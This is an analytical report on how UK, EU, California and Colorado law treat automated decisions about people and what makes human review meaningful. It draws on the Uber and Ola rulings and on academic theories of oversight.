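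But the Court did not define "draws strongly". A lender who follows the score in "almost every case" clearly does so, but one who also examines income, savings and the purpose of the loan may not. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off and only information when another treats it as one factor among several. A scoring company needs to know how its customers use its scores before it can tell whether it is complying with the law.

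### The United Kingdom's permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Parliament replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D came into force on 5 February 2026. According to the ICO, the law used to prohibit significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions, and now allows them if organisations provide safeguards.

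Article 22A applies the rules to decisions based solely on automated processing, meaning those taken with "no meaningful human involvement". This puts into statute a test that EU regulators had stated only in guidance. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The regulator's draft criteria for meaningful involvement, and Dutch rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, show how the idea works in practice.

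Article 22B still bans solely automated decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a strict public-interest test. The ban could cover an employer whose software takes account of a disability or a trade union post mentioned in a CV. Organisations also can't make such decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using data for listed purposes such as preventing crime.

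For other decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore widen or narrow the range of decisions these rules cover without passing a new Act.

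In Britain, the employer with two thousand applications no longer has to show that automation is necessary. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interest in filling the post, and it must provide the safeguards. The argument for the change is that unreviewed decisions can be quick and consistent, and that few people need a human to look at a routine approval. Anyone who objects can still reach a person.

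Relying on safeguards instead of a ban disadvantages people who do not object. Under a ban, the employer has to justify deciding without a person before it rejects anyone, whereas safeguards require the applicant to read the notice, understand it and respond, perhaps after somebody else has taken the job. Recruitment research commissioned by the ICO suggests that this is a real obstacle, because participants reported a limited understanding of how automated decisions work.

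### What the EU's data omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would rewrite parts of the GDPR and several other data laws. It is separate from the July 2026 amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

The Commission's text would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the existing three situations: contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The main practical change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current guidance, a rejected job applicant can argue that the employer had enough recruiters to read the CVs. The Commission's wording would largely remove that argument.

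European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Strictly, a rule that allows something "only" in three situations still forbids it in all others. But losing the explicit right could still influence how courts read the article, and the wider contract exception would matter even if they read the rest as before.

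The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, was more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In April, the country chairing the negotiations wrote in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its new text "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But it also explained in an addition to the preamble that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it.

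The April text thus kept the form of the current article but accepted much of the substance of the Commission's change. Because a preamble guides courts without creating rules of its own, judges would have somewhat more room to ask whether an employer needed to automate. The Council of the EU's later note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), reported on 11 June that the latest draft had changed neither the provision on Article 22 nor the explanation in the preamble.

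Member states' ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) describes a 179-page text in which the most prominent changes for advertisers concern cookies and the definition of personal data. If the wording on automated decisions has not changed since June, the Council will enter the talks defending the prohibition but accepting a looser test of necessity.

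Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany complained, among other things, that the Commission had not assessed the effects of the changes in advance. The Council of the EU noted in June that many other delegations had raised the same concern. The governments therefore had no official estimate of how many more decisions companies would automate under a looser Article 22 test.

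The European Parliament has not adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report, which largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). This suggests that Parliament may be more protective than the Commission, but members can still change the draft, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

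Talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission had not begun by 23 November, according to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026). Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped that Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, expected Parliament's internal negotiations to run past February. The existing Article 22 continues to apply until the institutions agree on a new text.

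### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

In all these versions, the duties apply only when no person decides, so an organisation can try to escape them by adding a person to the process.

Suppose the employer wants to reject nearly all of its two thousand applicants. Reviewing the CVs properly, at five minutes each, would take about 167 hours. If the employer openly automates the rejections, British law requires it to notify the applicants and deal with their challenges. If 60 applicants ask for a person to reconsider, and each request takes ten minutes, handling the requests would take ten hours. A recruiter who instead approved every rejection, at seven seconds each, would finish in less than four hours, and the employer could tell itself that a human had made the decisions.

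The figures are invented, but they show why replacing a ban with safeguards reduces but does not remove the temptation to use a nominal reviewer. Under the ban, a nominal reviewer can make a forbidden process appear lawful, while under the British rules the employer saves only the cost of the safeguards. Using one is unlawful in both cases because the reviewer's involvement is not meaningful, so a company's choice will depend partly on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

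The applicants are worse off with the nominal reviewer than with an openly automated decision. They lose the notice and the right to have a person reconsider their case, and they get only seven seconds of attention from someone who was not expected to disagree with the software.

Evidence on how often this happens is poor. In the UK, 1% of businesses report automated decision-making, but that figure leaves out any that wrongly call their tools "decision support". In its impact assessment, the ICO also cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

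Those percentages cover AI use in general, including uses that make no decisions about people. They are also self-reported by the organisations, so a recruiter who glances at every score and one who rereads every CV could both report checking. The survey would have to record what reviewers looked at, and whether they ever changed a result, to show how many of these checks would satisfy Article 22A.

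The ICO reports that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% of the automated uses were fully autonomous. The survey behind these figures probably defined "automated" more broadly than the law does. If so, people play some part in almost all of these uses, and the new articles apply only where their involvement is not meaningful.

At first, the organisation judges whether its own human review is meaningful, just as a provider under the AI Act classifies its own product. The organisation must be able to justify that judgement to a regulator. The applicant sees only a rejection email, which doesn't show whether a recruiter considered the application.

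The SCHUFA judgment is a partial answer, because a court can look at how closely results follow the score. If a recruiter approves 1,990 of the software's 2,000 recommendations, there is reason to ask what the recruiter contributed. The approval rate doesn't prove that the recruiter contributed nothing, since the software may have been right 1,990 times. A regulator would need to know what happened when it was wrong.

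Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, objects more fundamentally that the focus on human control in EU policy is "insufficient and misguided", because earlier research on how people work with machines had already shown the limits of such control. She also warns that once human oversight is built into legal procedures, it becomes harder to question whether it works. Her argument applies to the safeguards as well as the trigger, since a person who reconsiders a rejection on request may defer to the score as the first reviewer did.

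Lawmakers can also write rules that still apply when an organisation adds a nominal human reviewer. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess the effects on data protection before it uses systematic and extensive automated evaluations of people to make significant decisions. This duty is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under a similar transparency rule, British central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The ICO counted more than 100 systems on the register of these tools in November 2025.

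Such triggers are harder to evade, but they also cover cases in which a competent person makes the decision. A benefits officer who reads a risk score, interviews the claimant and then rejects the software's advice has still used an influential tool. In that case, it is reasonable to require the department to publish a description of the tool. Requiring it to offer the claimant a second human decision would be harder to justify, because a person already made the first.

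## How California and Colorado write human involvement into law

Three sets of rules in California and Colorado apply at different levels of human involvement. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply when software replaces a human decision. SB 947, a separate California law, restricts employers who rely solely or primarily on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado's SB 26-189 applies once a system's output has more than a trivial influence on an important decision, even if a competent person makes that decision. Businesses must comply with the California regulations and Colorado's law from 1 January 2027, and SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027.

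### California's three-part test

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people rights over the data that businesses hold about them. It generally does not apply to charities or public bodies. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define "automated decisionmaking technology" as a computerised system that handles personal data and fully or "substantially" replaces human decisions.

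A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer's involvement to count, he or she must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

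The recruiter who approves two thousand rejections at seven seconds each cannot have analysed the CVs, so the software still counts as replacing a human decision, even if she understands the scores and has full authority to overturn them. If she properly considers each CV alongside its score, the software falls outside the definition, and her employer has no duties to applicants under the rules on automated decisions. The regulations set no minimum time for a review, so the agency and the courts will have to decide how brief one can be.

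The rules also apply only to a "significant decision", meaning one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Work includes hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal and assigning tasks to employees. Advertising does not count, and the gym's booking program would not either. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any decision with a serious enough effect, whereas California's closed list can leave gaps, as the AI Act's Annex III does.

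### What a business owes when no person decides

A business that uses such technology for a significant decision must notify people before it processes their data for that purpose. The notice must explain in plain language what decision the system will make, how it works and how the business will use the output. If a person takes part but does not meet the three-part test, the notice must also describe that person's role, such as what a nominal reviewer of job applications does.

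People can then opt out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop using the technology on that person's data within 15 business days. Anyone can also ask how the system reached its output about them and how the business used that output.

The opt-out has wide exceptions. A business need not offer one if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output, considers the information they submit and has authority to change the decision. An employer that is hiring needs neither an opt-out nor an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant may get a notice and an explanation but have no right to a human decision. The employer's duties arise because no person made the decision, yet it need not offer human review if its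 use of the software meets these conditions, which is close to the AI Act's concern with product quality.

The business must also carry out a risk assessment that weighs the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to them, the business and the public. It must record the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. For uses that began before the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027. Businesses must report basic information about their 2026 and 2027 assessments to the agency by 1 April 2028. California thus uses the absence of a human to decide which systems are covered, and then requires a risk analysis.

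### How the definition narrowed

The California Privacy Protection Agency's first drafts covered far more human decisions. In November 2023, it circulated a definition of automated decisionmaking technology that included any system used as "whole or part" of a process to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". This could have covered a CV score that a recruiter merely consulted. The agency's fact sheet for public meetings in 2024, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT) Regulations*, described the technology as something that makes decisions "or that a person relies upon to make a decision".

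The California Privacy Protection Agency's formal proposal of November 2024, *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), was somewhat narrower. It covered technology that "substantially" facilitated a human decision, meaning that the person used the output as "a key factor". The agency gave two examples involving spreadsheets. It counted a business as using automated decision-making if it ran a statistical analysis of its best managers' data and promoted junior staff who shared their characteristics. It did not count a manager's use of a spreadsheet to combine the evaluation scores that colleagues gave each employee, because the spreadsheet only organised human judgements.

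LAist reports that businesses and their representatives submitted 90% of the comments on the draft rules before the 2024 meetings. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the proal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions and exceeded the agency's authority. State legislators also objected. In *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), which 18 of them signed according to IAPP's *California legislators challenge independence of CPPA rulemaking authority*, they reminded the agency that the Legislature had considered many AI bills in 2024.

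The agency's board narrowed key definitions on 4 April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reports that board member Alastair Mactaggart warned that if the board passed the earlier rules, "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board that the regulations could have "significant unintended consequences" and impose substantial costs. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes the letter and a response from Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, who said the letter repeated industry talking points. Although the letter followed the cuts, Newsom noted that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff for a year.

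In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency explained that it wanted to focus for now on "a higher-risk use", namely use without any human involvement. It also wanted to simplify compliance and move closer to other jurisdictions' rules, as some commenters had asked. Risk was therefore one reason the agency chose a trigger based on human involvement. That reason is sound only if human reviewers make decisions safer, which the evidence does not always support.

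The agency also shortened the list of significant decisions. It removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services, although a separate California law allows only doctors and other licensed professionals to make certain health insurance denials. Assigning work now counts only for employees, which leaves out independent contractors such as many delivery drivers. The agency reserved the right to widen both definitions later.

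### Objections from both sides

Unions and civil society groups argued that the changes greatly weakened the rules. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment* (2025) cited a staff estimate that only 10% of the firms under the CCPA would still have to follow the rules on automated decisions. It also objected that an employer could exempt itself by deciding that its software did not replace human judgement. The employer would not have to tell the workers or the agency that the software existed, so nobody could challenge that decision.

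The coalition overstated its case in claiming that "even a modicum of human involvement" would be enough to escape the rules, because a reviewer must pass all three parts of the test. Its point about self-certification is harder to answer. The agency also deleted a duty to notify people after an adverse decision, so a worker whose employer wrongly considers itself exempt gets no notice before or after the decision and may never learn that software played a part in a dismissal.

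CalChamber, which represents employers, still objected to the narrower rules when the board adopted them on 24 July 2025. It predicted "significant harm to the state's already-struggling economy" and complained that the board had seemingly ignored about 400 pages of public comments.

### Relying solely or primarily on software

SB 947 partly fills the gap for workers facing discipline or dismissal. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), the Legislature passed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the new bill in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law covers both public and private employers, but it does not cover hiring, so it does not help the applicants in the CV example.

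Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It may rely *primarily* on one only if it directs a person to corroborate the decision. If the system plays a smaller part, the employer has no duty to corroborate the decision or to notify the worker.

Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker for scanning too few parcels. If the company dismisses him because of the flag alone, it relies solely on the system. If the flag is the main reason but a manager first checks it against other evidence, the company relies primarily on the system. If supervisors had already documented serious misconduct and the flag added to the case, the company could argue that it relied on the system neither solely nor primarily. The law doesn't define either word, so employers, officials and courts will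 have to decide how much weight makes reliance "primary".

The person who corroborates the decision may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

However, the reviewer may also corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output. In the warehouse, a manager could reread the scan logs, confirm that the count was low and stop there. The logs might not show that the worker's scanner was broken for two days. When McNerney introduced the bill, his office promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Later, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026),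 it mentioned only "verification", which describes the final law more accurately.

An employer that relied primarily on a system must tell the worker so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a person corroborated the system's output and give a human contact. The worker can then request a meaningful description of which of their data the system used. This requirement restores, for one group of decisions, a kind of notice that the privacy agency had deleted.

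SB 947 also addresses self-certification by placing a burden of proof on the employer. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This makes a nominal reviewer a weaker defence, because the employer needs evidence of what the reviewer did. The worker still has to find out that the system was involved, which is difficult if the employer has decided that it did not rely primarily on the system and sent no notice.

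The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, a company that dismissed 100 people without corroboration would face $50,000 in penalties, which a large employer could absorb. The other remedies may matter more. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees in court, and the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) lists reinstatement among the Commissioner's remedies. The law does not expressly give workers a right to sue.

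A union can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement sets pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. The union could negotiate stricter corroboration than the statute requires, or trade some of the protection for something its members value more. Unlike an individual right to an explanation, this gives workers a collective say in how their employer uses the technology.

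### Colorado replaces its high-risk systems

Colorado's first attempt looked more like the EU AI Act. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, making Colorado the first US state with a comprehensive AI law, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The Act's main duties applied to developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, who had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that businesses criticised these duties as too broad. The Act never took effect, and Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026.

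Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the high-risk label. It applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law excludes clerical uses, routine scheduling, advertising and fraud prevention. It also exempts many healthcare organisations from most of its duties, except in employment decisions.

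Colorado's test is close to the "key factor" wording that California abandoned a year earlier. If a recruiter reads every CV alongside its score, California's rules don't cover the software, but Colorado's do if the scores affect whom she rejects. An employer in Colorado therefore gains little by adding a nominal reviewer, but the law also burdens employers whose reviewers do their job well.

A deployer must notify people before using such a system. If the decision goes against them, it has 30 days to describe the system's role and explain their rights. They can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must:

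- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it; and
- not "default to the system output".

This is more demanding than California's test, because the reviewer has to examine the evidence behind the score. But deployers have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If nearly two thousand rejected applicants all asked for one, the employer might argue that reviewing every CV would take unreasonably long. The right could therefore be weakest where software rejects the most people. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and these could limit that argument.

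Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and offenders usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the state's Department of Law would need an extra two-fifths of a full-time post. That is very little for a law that covers employers, banks, landlords and public agencies.

Colorado's 2026 law changed organisations' duties more than the test for which systems it covers. Under the 2024 Act, a system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one, so reliance on the system already helped determine the category. The 2026 law changes the wording but keeps a similar test, and it still lists the areas of life it covers. The 2024 Act required organisations to look for discrimination in advance and offered an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The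 2026 law relies mainly on notice, correction and review after a decision has gone against someone, although existing discrimination law still applies.

### The three triggers compared

| Law | Trigger | What the human must do | Enforcement and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Software makes a significant decision without qualifying human involvement | To keep the software outside the rules: understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision | The remedies of the CCPA |
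| California's SB 947 | An employer relies solely (banned) or primarily (allowed with conditions) on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the same data; the employer may not use output that fails this check | $500 per violation, plus possible injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | On request after an adverse outcome, and where commercially reasonable: reconsider the decision using primary evidence, without defaulting to the output | Attorney general only, under the state's consumer protection law; usually 60 days to correct a violation, until 2030 |

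## What makes human involvement meaningful

A recruiter with a login and an override button may still have no real influence on who gets an interview. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need enough time, and permission to act on that view. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and regulators have tried to turn such demands into conditions that can be checked.

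### Tracking and tracing

In their 2018 theory of meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which Crick summarises.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons.
- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour leads back to people who can understand their role in it and bear responsibility for the consequences.

Suppose the CV software marks an applicant down for an 18-month employment gap that she spent in cancer treatment. Her illness is a good reason to ignore the gap. The process tracks that reason if the software disregards medical gaps, or if a recruiter reads her cover letter and corrects the score. Tracing requires someone, perhaps the manager who chose the cut-off, to have understood how the software treats gaps and to be able to answer for the rejection. A manager who bought the tool without knowing that it penalised gaps does not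 meet this requirement, even if she signed the contract.

Both conditions apply to the people and software as a whole, so a process could meet them without anyone reviewing individual cases. If the software handles medical gaps properly and a well-informed manager is responsible for it, its rejections may be under meaningful human control and still count as solely automated decisions under Article 22.

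Tracking also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. The employer wants to fill the post cheaply and the applicant wants a fair hearing, and software can respond well to the employer's reasons but not to the applicant's. Somebody has to decide which reasons count before anyone can test for tracking.

### Four conditions for the overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the overseer. It treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms, and argues that overseers are effective if and only if they have all of the following:

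- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. People lack self-control in this sense if they are badly short of sleep, or if the work is so dull that their attention inevitably drifts.
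- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Effective oversight therefore means that the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overturns high scores for applicants of colour is fully responsible, but his oversight is not effective because his intentions are not fitting.

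Reviewers can also have the wrong intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfair scores. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. And if reviewers must file a report whenever they override the software, those who expect trouble explaining a change may leave a bad score alone.

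Organisations can address some of these problems by changing how they arrange the work. A reviewer who sees the score first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so an employer could show the score only after the reviewer has formed a view of the CV. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but that motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to want to oversee well.

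Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because someone overseeing a factory robot needs different powers from someone overseeing university admissions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. That is reasonable in a general theory, but an employer who wants to obey the law needs to know how much it requires.

Sterz and colleagues' theory fits risk regulation better than it fits a law based on agency, because they take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, including harm introduced by human intervention. By that standard, a reviewer who corrects most of the bad scores is doing well, even if applicants never learn that a score exists. Sterz and colleagues note that oversight could aim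 at human autonomy instead, and they see no inherent conflict between that aim and their conditions, but they do not develop that version.

### The UK regulator's draft criteria

British organisations apply the test of meaningful involvement inconsistently, according to evidence that the ICO reports. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) therefore proposes criteria for the person involved, who should:

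- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- be trained and qualified well enough to know how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong; and
- weigh the relevant data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases without human review. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

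The ICO gives the example of an HR manager who reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about repeated lateness. It accepts this as meaningful involvement but does not say whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation. The reviewer's authority seems to matter more here than the employee's chance to be heard.

The draft may also leave out simple rules. The ICO does not think a system makes its own decision when it only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. The employer's handwritten rule about driving licences could therefore escape the British safeguards, on the ground that a human made the decision when writing it. Yet the ICO does not count the design of a system as human involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The two positions are consistent only if applying a rule is clearly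 different from evaluating somebody, and that difference would be hard to see in a list of fifty simple rules about applicants.

The criteria may still change. The ICO published this draft text on 31 March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on the subject. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it asked companies for evidence on AI agents to inform that code.

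### Conditions for holding someone liable

When an AI-assisted decision harms somebody, courts need a similar test to decide whether the person who signed it was at fault. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spanish and French law on this question in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). According to the article, a person has effective control only if they can get the relevant information, understand how the system works, are really able to disagree with it, and have the power to step in. It also matters whether they actually exercised that control.

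| What the reviewer needs | Sterz and colleagues | ICO draft | Silva Urdaneta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the outcome | Causal power | Influence, discretion and authority | Real possibility of contradiction; effective power to intervene |
| Facts about the case | Epistemic access | Relevant data and factors | Access to relevant information |
| Understanding of the system | Epistemic access | Training and qualifications | Functional understanding |
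| Ability to pay attention and act | Self-control | No separate criterion | No separate condition |
| Willingness to do the job | Fitting intentions | No separate criterion | No separate condition |
| Records | No separate condition | The organisation should keep them | Evidence of control, but not a condition of it |

The lists agree that a reviewer needs authority, information and an understanding of the system, which are also the core of California's three-part test. They differ most over the reviewer's state of mind. Regulators can reasonably avoid this because inspectors cannot observe motivation directly, but inspectors can examine the bonus schemes, daily targets and shift patterns that affect how reviewers behave. A regulator who checks only authority and training could approve a job that no normal person could do well.

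Silva Urdaneta has good reason to treat traceability only as evidence, because keeping a log does not give a recruiter any control. A log of two thousand approvals shows only that she clicked two thousand times. If it also recorded which documents she opened and what she changed, it could help show that she exercised control.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's information.

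On paper this looks like strong oversight, and a lower court had accepted it. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the judge relied on the fact that two employees made the final decision and had to agree.

The appeal judges asked what those employees had contributed. For three of the four drivers, they concluded that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (ruling quoted in Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). Uber's evidence had several gaps.

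- **Competence:** Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, according to the court's words in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). This organisation supported the drivers' case.
- **Influence:** Uber did not explain how the employees had affected the decisions, as BDK Advokati notes.
- **Contact:** the court saw no evidence that Uber had given these three drivers a chance to put their side.
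- **Past cases:** WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

Biber adds that the messages closing the accounts did not mention any specific conduct. The court also took into account that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. Distance alone seems a weak objection, because someone in Kraków can read trip records as well as someone in London. The distance matters more if nobody on the team ever speaks to the driver.

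The court ruled differently on the remaining driver. Uber had told this driver what the alleged fraud was and held a personal interview before closing the account. The court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. But an interview shows only that the driver could speak, and the interviewer may have had no intention of changing the result. A company that wanted to do the minimum could respond to the ruling by scheduling short phone calls.

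The court found insufficient evidence that Uber's reviewers did more than approve the software's suggestions, but it did not find that they approved all of them. The judgment is still a useful precedent because the company can produce its training records and past decisions, whereas a driver cannot see how the risk team works.

Three drivers in the Ola case wanted information about automated processes, including the fraud probability scores that Ola gave them. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports that the lower court's ruling was the first their lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of that found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. On appeal, the court largely granted the drivers' requests. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that Ola had to give the drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. Ola could not refuse everything by citing trade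 secrets.

The court limited this right to explanation to solely automated decisions, so the Uber driver who had an interview also lost the claim to have the software explained. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He notes that Austria's data protection regulator took a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch approach, better human review can leave the affected person with less information about the software.

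The argument over Uber's reviewers continues. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the company €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequately informing them. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute decisions.

### What the human is there to do

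Uber's two employees were supposed to catch false accusations of fraud, but organisations also put people into automated processes for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes the roles these people play. The roles Crick lists include correcting errors, justifying decisions, providing accountability, adding friction and acting as an interface.

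The conditions that matter most depend on the person's role. Someone who corrects errors needs expertise and the case file. Someone who adds friction slows a process so that the organisation does not act hastily, and a target for cases per hour would undermine that. Someone who serves as an interface needs to listen to drivers or applicants and pass on what they say. The ICO's criteria fit error correction best. An employer might satisfy them with a skilled reviewer whom no applicant can reach, which would help accuracy but do little for the applicant's agency.

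When the overseer's role is unclear, failures of oversight are also hard to recognise. An employer might appoint a recruiter mainly so that somebody is accountable for rejections, then tell regulators that the recruiter corrects the software's mistakes. The employer may never have given the recruiter the time or training to do that.

### The organisation around the reviewer

A clear role and a good reviewer are not enough if the organisation depends on the reviewer never failing. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) that institutions should expect overseers to be fallible and plan for those who lack competence or have bad incentives. As Crick puts it, Laux shifts attention from the individual reviewer to the surrounding institution, including its incentives and capacity.

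An employer could apply this idea by having a separate team recheck a random sample of approved rejections and letting reviewers report unrealistic targets to someone other than their manager. Simply adding reviewers would achieve less. Uber already required two employees to agree, but a second opinion adds little if both see the same alert, work to the same target and never hear from the driver.

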